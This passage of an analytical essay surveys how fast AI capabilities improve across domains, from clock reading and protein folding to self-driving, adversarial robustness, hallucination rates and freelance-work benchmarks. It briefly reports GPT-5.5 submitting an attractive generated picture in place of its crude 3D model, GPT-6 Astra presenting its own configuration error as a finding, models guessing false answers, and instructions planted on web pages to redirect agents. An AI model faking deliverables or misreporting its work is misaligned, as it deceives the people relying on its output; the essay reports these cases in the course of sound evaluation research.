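Clock reading is a clearer case of neglect. *Lost in Time* (2025) notes that none of the main visual benchmarks it reviewed specifically tested analogue clocks or calendars, although in 2022 researchers had published a way to generate clocks for training. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025), Fu, González and colleagues suspect that training sets contain too few clocks showing different times.

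In April 2026, *State Beyond Appearance* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro read 22.0% of clean clock images to within a minute. Molmo2, an open model with eight billion parameters, read 39.4%. A four-billion-parameter Alibaba model scored 16.8% before training aimed at reading dials and 67.2% afterward. Since this training quadrupled a small model's score and moved it ahead of one of Google's best models, missing training is a much better explanation for the low scores than a limit of the methods.

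The trained model was still off by 24 minutes on average. Since two thirds of its answers were almost exactly right, the others must have been wrong by more than an hour on average. Its skill may also be narrow. Fu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on clocks and then tested it on different ones, and they doubt that models learn a general ability to tell the time rather than patterns in their training images.

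Newer models may be better at reading clocks. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (November 2026), a paper about generating pictures of clocks, uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, alongside a specialised clock reader, to read the results. This suggests some trust in the models, but it doesn't measure their accuracy.

### Better sight or better tools

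Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with and without tools on three kinds of visual material. The tools let it crop images and run code.

| Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Chartography (specialised charts) | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| BenchCAD (3D parts) | 0.366 | 0.821 |

Tools make little difference on GDP.pdf, where the model has to find and combine information in contracts, dosage tables and company filings. Most of that information is text or printed numbers, which models now read well on their own.

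Chartography covers 100 specialised chart types, such as contour maps and wind roses, and many questions require accurately estimating a value from a line or shape. With code, a model can find the pixels that belong to a curve and use the axis to convert their positions into values, instead of judging by eye. Anthropic found that using tools was often a cheaper way to raise the score than longer reasoning. Scores without tools rose from 17.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 29.6% for Opus 5, but that gain is much smaller than the 53 points that tools add.

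In BenchCAD, the model sees pictures of an industrial part and writes a program that builds it. The score is the volume shared by the original and the copy, divided by the volume the two cover together. Here the tools also let the model render its attempt and compare it with the original, so the gain reflects the model's ability to check its work as well as its ability to read images.

Models' own vision has improved on ScreenSpot-Pro, where Astra without tools scores the same as Claude Mythos Preview with them. An agent that can find a button without tools takes fewer steps and, on a screen that keeps changing, is more likely to click the button before it moves.

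OpenAI reports that Astra reads sheet music much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On transcribing string quartet scores, where 1 is a perfect transcription, GPT-5.6 Sol got 0.19 and Astra got 0.84. OpenAI labels its ScreenSpot-Pro results as achieved without tools but doesn't label the sheet music results that way, so the improvement could have come from better vision, from tools, or from both.

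## Earlier jumps when a large laboratory entered a problem

In most of the cases so far, companies were improving general models. Large laboratories had earlier built single-task systems for the board game Go, translation between major languages, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, and results improved sharply in all four. These cases are useful because, unlike OSWorld, each has a long record of how fast the field progressed before the laboratory entered it.

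### Protein structure before DeepMind

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which depends on their sequence. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years, so biologists have tried for half a century to predict it from the sequence.

Some early successes were suspect because the predictors already knew the answers. In 1994 a group led by John Moult started CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and assessors judge the predictions without knowing who made them. The main score is GDT-TS. Software lays the predicted structure over the real one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (P₁ to P₈):

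GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, slightly less than the width of a carbon atom. If the four percentages are 40, 65, 85 and 98, the score is 72. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough guide to the scale. A score of 20 is little better than random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

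At the first contest, the only reliable method was to copy the structure of a related protein, and predictions for proteins without known relatives were essentially random. At the second, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Methods improved until 2002, but according to Lupas and colleagues, progress then largely stopped until 2016.

Academic groups ended the standstill. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other. Researchers can therefore compare related proteins from many species to infer which parts are close together. They began trying this in the 1990s, but could not reliably separate direct contacts from indirect correlations until about 2010. Around 2016, they began using deep learning to predict contacts more accurately.

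### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, entered CASP in 2018 with a system called AlphaFold and came first. AlphaFold had taken two years to develop, according to *DeepMind Stops Playing Games, Debuts AI Software for Predicting Protein Structures* (Feldman, 2018).

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed that year, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that AlphaFold had advanced about 1.8 times as far as expected from the recent trend. The runner-up's advance almost exactly matched the trend, so the field achieved a little over half of AlphaFold's improvement without DeepMind.

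The first AlphaFold predicted the probability of each possible distance between every pair of amino acids, then adjusted the protein's shape until it best fitted those predictions. Jinbo Xu's academic group had published a similar method a few weeks before the results, but it used only the most likely distance for each pair. AlQuraishi credited about half of AlphaFold's gain to good ideas, such as using all the probabilities, and half to engineering.

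For the 2020 contest DeepMind built a completely different system, AlphaFold 2. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how it works:

1. Software finds related proteins in public databases and lines up their sequences.
2. A network passes information back and forth between these sequences and a table of all pairs of amino acids. It is designed to keep the pairs consistent with one another, since the distances among any three points have to form a possible triangle.
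3. A second network starts with every amino acid at the same point and moves and rotates each one into place.
4. The system feeds its result back in and refines it several times.

DeepMind trained both networks together to reduce the error in the final structure. It also used a trained version to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins whose structures were unknown, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new version on a mixture of these and known structures.

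AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions scored below 60. All the teams worked on the same proteins with largely the same public data, so this gap is better evidence of DeepMind's contribution than a rise in scores over time would be.

AlphaFold 2's result was so good that one assessor wondered whether its developers had cheated. As a test, Lupas's group proposed a protein whose structure it had failed to work out for almost ten years, despite having X-ray data. With AlphaFold 2's prediction, the group solved the structure easily.

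The best scores on hard proteins were about 40 in 2016, over 60 in 2018 and above 80 in 2020. Measured against a reference level of 95, the gap fell from 55 points to under 15 in four years, a half-life of about two years or slightly less. This estimate is approximate because the proteins differ between contests, but OSWorld's half-life was much shorter, at five to six months.

Even a well-informed specialist did not expect the gap to close so quickly. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi wrote that after the 2018 contest he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. His forecast allowed for the recent speed-up but was still wrong by most of a decade.

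Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 was still much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, or when a protein's shape depended mainly on contact with other kinds of protein. It also predicts only the final shape, not how the protein folds or how it changes when it binds to something.

### Go, translation and weather

By 2015, Go programs that chose moves by simulating many possible continuations had played at strong amateur level for several years. DeepMind's AlphaGo kept this method and added two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. DeepMind trained the networks on human games, then on games the program played against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, about two years after the project began.

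In translation, Google was replacing its own system, which matched and rearranged phrases, with a neural network. Phrase-based systems had dominated for many years, and neural networks had only recently begun to rival them on public tests. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) had people rate translations from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the old system scored 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. The new system closed 87% of the gap between the old one and human translators in that direction, and between 58% and 87% across six directions between English and Spanish, French or Chinese. The test used isolated, fairly simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, and Google left longer texts for later work.

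Google's advantage was mostly scale. On a public English–French test, its single model scored 38.95 on BLEU, slightly below the 39.2 that a rival neural system had already reached. But Google's internal collections of translated text were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones, and the company made neural translation fast enough to use in a product.

Wu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward similar to BLEU, based on word overlap. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. Google left this step out when it tested the system on its own data.

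Weather forecasting was already improving, as meteorologists refined their physics-based models year after year. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, trained a network on 39 years of past weather, reconstructed by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. Forty of these steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one chip.

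GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. That figure doesn't measure how much more accurate it was. On one headline measure of air pressure patterns, its error was 7–14% smaller. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of the comparison because the reference data for it was unreliable.

The scoring rule also favoured GraphCast slightly. It penalises a forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place twice, once for the storm it predicts and once for the storm it misses. Training a network on this kind of error therefore produces smooth forecasts that avoid extreme values. When Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts by the amount that most improved their scores, GraphCast still won on 88% of the measures, so smoothing explains little of its lead. Smoothing matters more for extreme weather,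 where the peak values are important.

Forecasting centres took another two to three years to put such models into regular service. ECMWF began running its own AI model alongside its physics model in February 2025 and reports gains of up to 20% on some measures (ECMWF, 2025). The American weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a version of GraphCast further trained on its own data, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. Shi (2026) describes NOAA's model as a complement to physics-based forecasting. At launch, NOAA was still trying to improve hurricane intensity predictions in a related set of forecasts, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

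ECMWF notes that its AI model still depends on traditional forecasting for its training data and for the description of current weather that each forecast starts from.

### How neglected these problems were

Researchers were already working on each of these problems. AlQuraishi counted dozens of academic groups in protein structure prediction, with perhaps a few hundred researchers, compared with about ten at DeepMind, but he still called the problem "badly neglected". Drug companies had spent almost nothing on it, and university laboratories had hardly any professional software engineers. Academic groups also tended to keep their methods secret until each contest ended, so they learned from one another only every two years.

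What most of these fields lacked was a large machine-learning team with a single goal. The training itself was not very expensive:

| System | Main training data | One training run |
|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system | Translated sentences | 96 graphics chips, 6 days |
| AlphaFold 2 | Public protein structures | 128 processor cores, about 11 days |
| GraphCast | ECMWF's weather archive | 32 AI chips, about 4 weeks |

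The translation figure is for the public English–French data, and Google's product presumably needed more. The table also leaves out failed experiments, which may have taken far more resources than the final runs. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind probably would not have found its simple solution in 2018 without the staff and computers to try many complicated ones first.

### Entries that failed, and why they matter

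IBM tried to turn Watson, the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, into a tool for recommending cancer treatments. IBM had money, staff and partnerships with well-known hospitals. But one partner, MD Anderson in Texas, gave up its Watson project after a few years, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its health data business. Nobody could score Watson's recommendations the way CASP scores predicted protein structures, because doctors often disagree about the best treatment and its effect on a patient may not be clear for years.

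OpenAI's robotics team trained a robot hand in simulation and had it solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019, although the hand often dropped the cube. The company closed the team in 2021. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba blamed a shortage of data and said the company could progress faster in fields with more of it. The closure shows only that other work looked more promising, not that OpenAI couldn't have solved the problem.

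Large laboratories' less dramatic results are easy to forget. Facebook's researchers built a Go program at about the same time as AlphaGo, but it stayed at amateur level. Tencent entered a public protein prediction server, tFold, in the 2020 CASP contest. tFold was the best automatic server on the protein from Lupas's group, but AlphaFold 2 scored around 80 on that protein and the next-best groups around 55. Tencent is a large company with an AI laboratory, so a list of large entrants to protein prediction should include it as well as DeepMind.

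Leaving out such cases can greatly inflate the apparent success rate. Suppose that laboratories enter 20 problems and make a large jump in five, a success rate of 25%. If people remember all five successes but only three of the 15 failures, the rate appears to be five out of eight, or 63%. (These numbers are invented, since nobody seems to have compiled a full list of entries.)

The same bias affects the apparent speed. AlphaGo took about two years and AlphaFold about four, but an average of the two leaves out projects that closed after four years or are still running. If DeepMind had stopped working on protein prediction after 2018, people would probably remember AlphaFold as a good contest entry.

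Laboratories also choose which problems to work on. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi notes that DeepMind prefers problems with clear objectives, plenty of data and a difficulty that machine learning can address. Its success rate on such problems would overstate its chances of solving a problem picked at random. Even the successes look smoother than they were, because the public rarely hears about the methods DeepMind abandoned.

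This objection is weaker for weather forecasting, because several teams succeeded at about the same time. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) lists GraphCast, FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's own system among the models that can match or beat physics-based ones. FourCastNet came from a team led by the chip maker NVIDIA, and Pangu-Weather came from Huawei. Since different teams succeeded with different networks, the problem was probably ready for machine learning, and the talent of any one laboratory mattered less.

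### What carries over to language models

The protein case is a good reason not to treat years of flat scores as a limit. CASP results showed almost no progress from 2002 to 2010, yet ten years later DeepMind had largely solved the prediction of single protein structures. The field already looked promising in 2010 because it had a trusted score and a growing public archive of structures. Watson's advisers lacked a comparable score, and OpenAI's roboticists had no such archive.

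It is harder to apply the time these jumps took to language models. DeepMind could design AlphaFold 2 around the geometry of proteins because the system only had to predict their structures. A company that wants a language model to read clocks or use a spreadsheet has to add the skill without damaging the model's other skills. But the model already understands instructions and has broad knowledge, and the company already has the infrastructure to train it. These advantages may explain why computer use improved over months and protein prediction over years.

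The cause of the jump is also easier to identify in a single-task system. A language model might get better at proteins as a side effect of training on computer code, but AlphaFold 2 could not. It did benefit from general advances in method, since the attention mechanism at its core came from language processing.

The largest difference may be how long the data took to collect. DeepMind needed about four years for AlphaFold, but it trained on roughly 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over decades, at a cost that Lupas and colleagues put at many billions of dollars. GraphCast also depended on an existing archive, from ECMWF. Go was the only case in which the laboratory could generate as much data as it wanted, because a program can play the game and determine the winner. If a language-model skill has neither an archive nor a simulator, a forecast based on AlphaFold's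 four years would leave out data collection, which is most of the work.

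## Domains that stayed slow despite investment

Self-driving took much longer and cost much more than any of the single-task projects above. Companies had to gather most of their driving data on public roads, whereas the protein structures DeepMind used had already been collected. The cars also had to be far more reliable than a laboratory's system needs to be to win a contest. Robot manipulation, the defence of image classifiers against attack, and factual reliability have also failed to catch up quickly despite years of work.

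### Self-driving from the desert races to paid rides

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a 142-mile desert course. The best entry traveled a little over seven miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. In 2007 six vehicles completed 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base, following traffic rules among other moving cars.

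Driverless taxis took longer to arrive than those three years would have suggested. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, but Waymo, the company that grew out of it, did not open a service without safety drivers to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Bloomberg reported in 2022, citing McKinsey, that the industry had spent about $100 billion. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI that year, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

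In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing over 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its researchers had compared the first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The exact percentage is uncertain, because Waymo was studying its own cars and there were few serious crashes. The cars drive only in areas Waymo has prepared for and can get advice from remote staff, which makes their task easier than driving anywhere unaided.

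### Why the last failures take so long

Reducing a system's failures from one in 100 attempts to one in 100,000 means cutting its failure rate by a factor of 1,000, but it raises the success rate only from 99% to 99.999%. That improvement would be invisible on a chart of scores. In log-odds, however, it is a gain of 6.9, compared with 4.8 for the whole rise on OSWorld from 5% to 86%.

Cutting failures by a factor of 1,000 takes about ten halvings. That would take five years if each halving took six months, but almost 17 years if each took 20 months, the pace METR estimated for Tesla's software.

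Progress also makes failures harder to study. At one failure in 100, developers see ten in 1,000 attempts. At one in 100,000, they need a million attempts to see ten. Proving reliability is expensive for the same reason. The chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate, and this drops to 5% when

n ≈ 3 / p

It takes about 300,000 attempts without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 100,000. The RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in 2016. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it did better. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years.

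This explains much of the 13-year gap between the air-base race and the Phoenix service. The 2007 vehicles could already drive in traffic for a few hours. But American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once in 500,000 miles, and a 60-mile race provides almost no evidence of whether a vehicle can match that rate.

### Robot manipulation

Training data for robots that handle objects is slow to collect. In 2022 Google introduced RT-1, a model trained on about 130,000 demonstrations that people had recorded with 13 robots over 17 months, or fewer than 30 per robot per working day. In computer use, by comparison, Lai and colleagues ran several thousand virtual desktops at once. Simulated robots cost little to run, but simulators reproduce friction, soft materials and contact imperfectly, so skills learned in them can fail on a real robot.

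Investors have put a lot of money into robotics. Figure, which builds humanoid robots, announced more than $1 billion in new funding in September 2025, and Physical Intelligence, which develops general models for robots, raised $600 million two months later.

*RoboDojo* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 tasks for real robots. The simulated tasks test generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences of actions and open-ended instructions. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 27.6% on the benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

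That is a log-odds gain of 1.6 from Fable 5.1 to 5.2. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, the same two models went from 56.3% to 69.9%, a gain of 0.6. The extra 1.0 looks like catch-up, although scores on one benchmark may simply rise faster than on the other for the same improvement in ability. According to the announcement in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model also got better at controlling physical robots, including on tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained it for. This wording leaves open how much robot training the model received. Anthropic also says Fable 5.2 beat "most" of the systems built specifically for robots, so at least one presumably still does better.

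Results with physical robots are more modest. In one experiment by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, Claude models still had trouble making a robot move a beach ball precisely, and the experiment didn't include low-level motor control. The team also had language models supervise a separate model trained to control a robot. Anthropic reports that the pair did worse than the robot model alone. Earlier supervisors had greatly reduced the robot model's performance, but the best ones reduced it only a little and helped on tasks the robot model couldn't do by itself.

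### Image classifiers under attack

An image classifier names what a picture shows. By changing the pixels slightly, an attacker can make it give a wrong answer although a person would hardly notice any difference. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, measures this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats and ships. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The score is

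robust accuracy = share of pictures x for which f(x + δ) is right for every allowed change δ

where f is the classifier. Nobody can try every δ, so testers run a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, and sometimes add attacks designed for a particular defence. A better attack can lower a published score but never raise it. An ordinary classifier gets 94.8% of unaltered pictures right and 0% under attack.

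The main defence is adversarial training. Software searches for the change to each training picture that most increases the current model's error, and the model then trains on the altered picture. The table shows the best robust accuracy by year of publication, from RobustBench's list as of April 2026.

| Year | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
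| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

The 2024 model was still in first place in April 2026. The paper that introduced it, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimates that people would score only about 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. The gap to 90% fell from 46 points to 16 in six years, a half-life of about four years, compared with about half a year for OSWorld.

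RobustBench counted more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness by about 2020, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for the slow progress, at least in the early years. Lack of data is also a poor explanation, since the leading model on CIFAR-10 trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, whereas the dataset has 50,000 real training pictures. A 2023 model with a similar design and 50 million synthetic pictures had scored 70.7% under attack, so six times as many pictures and a larger network together raised the score by three points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the best score on RobustBench is 42.7%, from a model that gets 75.2% right without an attack.

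Some apparent progress was false. Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 list protect at most 1.35% of images. They seemed to work against the attacks their inventors tried but failed against stronger ones.

### Facts and guesses

Factual errors have worried developers of language models for years. In 2021, OpenAI was already training a version of GPT-3 to look up answers and cite web pages. Laboratories don't publish what they spend on reducing these errors, so the investment is harder to document than investment in self-driving.

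OpenAI's SimpleQA, a 2024 test of 4,326 short questions, counts wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined 35%. A ranking by correct answers alone would put GPT-4o ahead, although it gave far more wrong answers.

AA-Omniscience, a later test by the company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. A model that is right with probability p can expect

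p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

from answering, so it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Without the penalty, guessing always pays. In 2025 OpenAI researchers argued that tests without penalties had taught models to guess.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, a very good result at the time, but its hallucination rate was 88%, so it gave false answers to about 41% of all questions.

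*Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5 in 2026, 14 percentage points higher than for an earlier Opus model, even though Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis's general intelligence ranking at the time. By the same definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on SimpleQA in 2024 was 51%. The questions differ, so these figures don't form a trend, but they aren't evidence that models stop guessing as they generally improve.

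A model can easily get a low hallucination rate by declining most questions, but this makes it less useful. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, declined three quarters of the SimpleQA questions and had a rate of about 21%, but it answered only 5% correctly. Knowing which answers to withhold is harder. When the answer is on the web, developers can avoid much of the problem by letting the model search. OpenAI reported 90% on SimpleQA for a version of GPT-4o with search, though the model itself did not remember much more than before.

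### Paid remote work as a composite test

Freelance projects combine many of the skills covered so far. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that professionals had completed for pay, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human reviewers compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

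In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%). In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, apparently from an earlier count. No higher score seems to have appeared since, but Anthropic has released stronger models that may do better.

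Whether this progress is slow depends on the measure. The gap to a perfect score shrank from 97.5 points to 84.2 in about eight months, which implies a half-life of more than three years. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.0, or 0.25 a month, slightly faster than OSWorld in its first year and a half, but that figure is shaky because the starting score was only 2.5%.

The testing conditions also improved. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150. The newer set-up also adds a second agent that criticises the work until it approves it or the money runs out. Some of the gain therefore comes from better elicitation. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 8.3% and 6.3% with the same kind of set-up and a $50 budget. A considerable difference between models remains, though the budgets were unequal.

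Scoring is a serious obstacle here. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it scored new models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when people gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right program. A developer who used the automated judge's scores as a training reward would risk teaching agents to fake more pictures.

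Even a high score would leave work for people. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, unlike most jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own institute's work in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The best two met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have had to be revised or rejected. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit too low, which left 22% of runs without an answer, and then presented the failures as a finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up with six models, found that none met the standard for employees.

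### Testing the causes

Four explanations recur in these cases. The table is a rough judgement of where each applies.

| Domain | Costly real-world data | Failures must be very rare | Adapting adversary | Expensive scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Robot manipulation | Yes | In many uses | No | Partly |
| Image robustness | No | No | Yes | No |
| Factual reliability | No | In many uses | No | Partly |
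| Paid remote work | Partly | No | No | Yes |

None of the four causes applied to the fast cases: OSWorld, the simulated phone company and the long-context tests. These ran entirely in software, had automatic scoring and no attacker, and a score of 90% was considered excellent. This fits the explanation, but there are few cases, and the slow ones were picked because they were slow, so the comparison can't show how much each cause matters.

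Image robustness is the clearest test of whether an adversary slows progress, because data was plentiful and scoring was easy. Go programs also face opponents, but AlphaGo's fast progress was against ordinary ones, who play to win at Go in general. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker specifically against KataGo, a program stronger than any human, and the attacker won more than 97% of games. A defender has to withstand every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works and can look for it after the defender has finished training. Language-model agents face a similar problem when someone plants instructions on a web page.

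The protein and weather archives show that costly data delays progress only until somebody pays for it. RoboDojo raises the possibility that general models need less robot data than specialised ones did. Expensive scoring seems to slow progress less than one might expect, since remote-work scores rose quickly without an automatic judge. Developers may have raised those scores indirectly, by training on coding and computer use, which software can score.

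### Late or resistant

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said he was determined that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence at 16. He was wrong about the date, but in 2020 people in Phoenix could ride in cars without a driver. Sceptics who took the delay as proof that self-driving couldn't be done were more wrong than he was.

Robot manipulation may be going the same way, but a jump in simulation is weak evidence until tasks on real robots show one too. Results on remote work go back barely a year and began with models that almost always failed, so it is too early to conclude that this domain resists progress or to predict with confidence when models will succeed.

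Image robustness is the strongest candidate for a domain that resists investment. After eight years of published work, models remain 16 points below even the lower human reference level. The lack of progress since 2024 is weaker evidence, because some researchers may have switched to studying attacks on language models. Factual reliability is harder to classify. Models know more than they used to, but Opus 5's higher hallucination rate could mean either that it is hard to train models not to answer when unsure or that Anthropic gave priority to other things.

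Lists of slow domains also become misleading as solved problems are dropped from them. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, so their 65% average leaves out a success. If people likewise stop counting self-driving as an AI problem once they are used to driverless taxis, the remaining domains will look more resistant to progress than the original set was.

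## What a low score in an untargeted domain shows

Scores for image robustness stayed low through eight years of published work, which is good evidence that the problem is hard. Most low scores have no such history. If the best models get 5% on a test of, say, knitting patterns, a reader usually can't tell whether any developer has tried to do better. A domain is untargeted if, as far as outsiders know, no developer has tried to improve its models' performance there.

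People who play down such scores usually argue like this:

1. Models score low on the task.
2. Developers have not tried to improve them at it.
3. Other abilities that developers had ignored rose quickly once developers tried.
4. The low score is therefore weak evidence that models will remain unable to do the task.

### A worked example

Suppose that 30% of tasks of this kind are durably hard, meaning that models would still do badly after years of serious effort. (All the probabilities here are invented.) If nobody has made that effort, models will probably do badly whether the task is hard or not. Say that a low score has a probability of 0.95 if the task is durably hard and 0.85 if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives

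P(hard | low score) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 32%

The low score has moved the estimate by only two points. After two years of effort, a low score would be much more surprising for a task that wasn't durably hard. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20,

P(hard | low score after effort) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 66%

So the argument depends heavily on whether developers have tried, which is hard to know because companies rarely publish failed attempts. If there is a 50% chance that some laboratory has already spent two years on the task, the two probabilities become averages, 0.925 and 0.525, and the answer is 43%.

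The result depends even more on the starting estimate of 30%. Someone who starts at 60% ends at 63% after seeing a low score in a domain developers haven't worked on. The low score barely changes the estimate in either case, so the argument gives good reason not to call an ability out of reach, but no reason to call it near. Calling it near requires the third premise, and the slow domains and people's tendency to forget failures both weaken that premise.

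### Planning with blocks

Blocksworld is an old planning puzzle. The solver lists the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks on a table into a given arrangement, taking one block at a time from the top of a stack. Valmeekam and colleagues began testing language models on it in 2022. By September 2024 the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.5% of the puzzles, as they report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). "LRM" stands for large reasoning model, their name for models like OpenAI's o1 that reason at length before they answer.

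o1 solved 97.8% of the same 600 puzzles, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). That is a log-odds gain of 3.3. No company has an obvious reason to train a model to stack blocks, so the gain probably came from better reasoning in general, although the puzzles were public and could have found their way into the training data. If general reasoning was the cause, an untargeted domain rose without anyone turning to it.

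The gain was narrower than it looks. Researchers can disguise a planning problem without changing its logic by replacing the names of its objects and actions with unrelated words. Ordinary language models did very badly on disguised Blocksworld, so their 62.5% on the ordinary version probably came largely from having read similar puzzles. In Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the disguised ones. The original Blocksworld puzzles had three to five blocks and took up to 16 moves. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried o1 on puzzles with up to 20 blocks and on some with no solution, and concluded that its gains were "not general or robust". These results are from 2024 and don't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

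o1-preview also didn't always follow instructions about format. The researchers had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, translate its plans into the language that their checking software could read. Without that step, they would have marked some correct plans as wrong.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it has never met. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task on average.

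Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for years even though many teams worked on it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives the history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2020, 913 teams competed for $20,000, and the winner solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Most solvers over the next three years worked the same way. In 2024, with over $1 million in prizes, the best competition score rose to 53.5%. The new technique was test-time training, in which a system trains briefly on a task's examples before answering it. Late that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed that a language model could make real progress on ARC-AGI-1 by reasoning at length. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

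Someone who had applied the 66% from the worked example in 2023 would have favored the wrong conclusion. But a few small prizes represent less effort than two years of work at a large laboratory. The low scores were also evidence about the methods of the time, since even the largest models that answer without reasoning first still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

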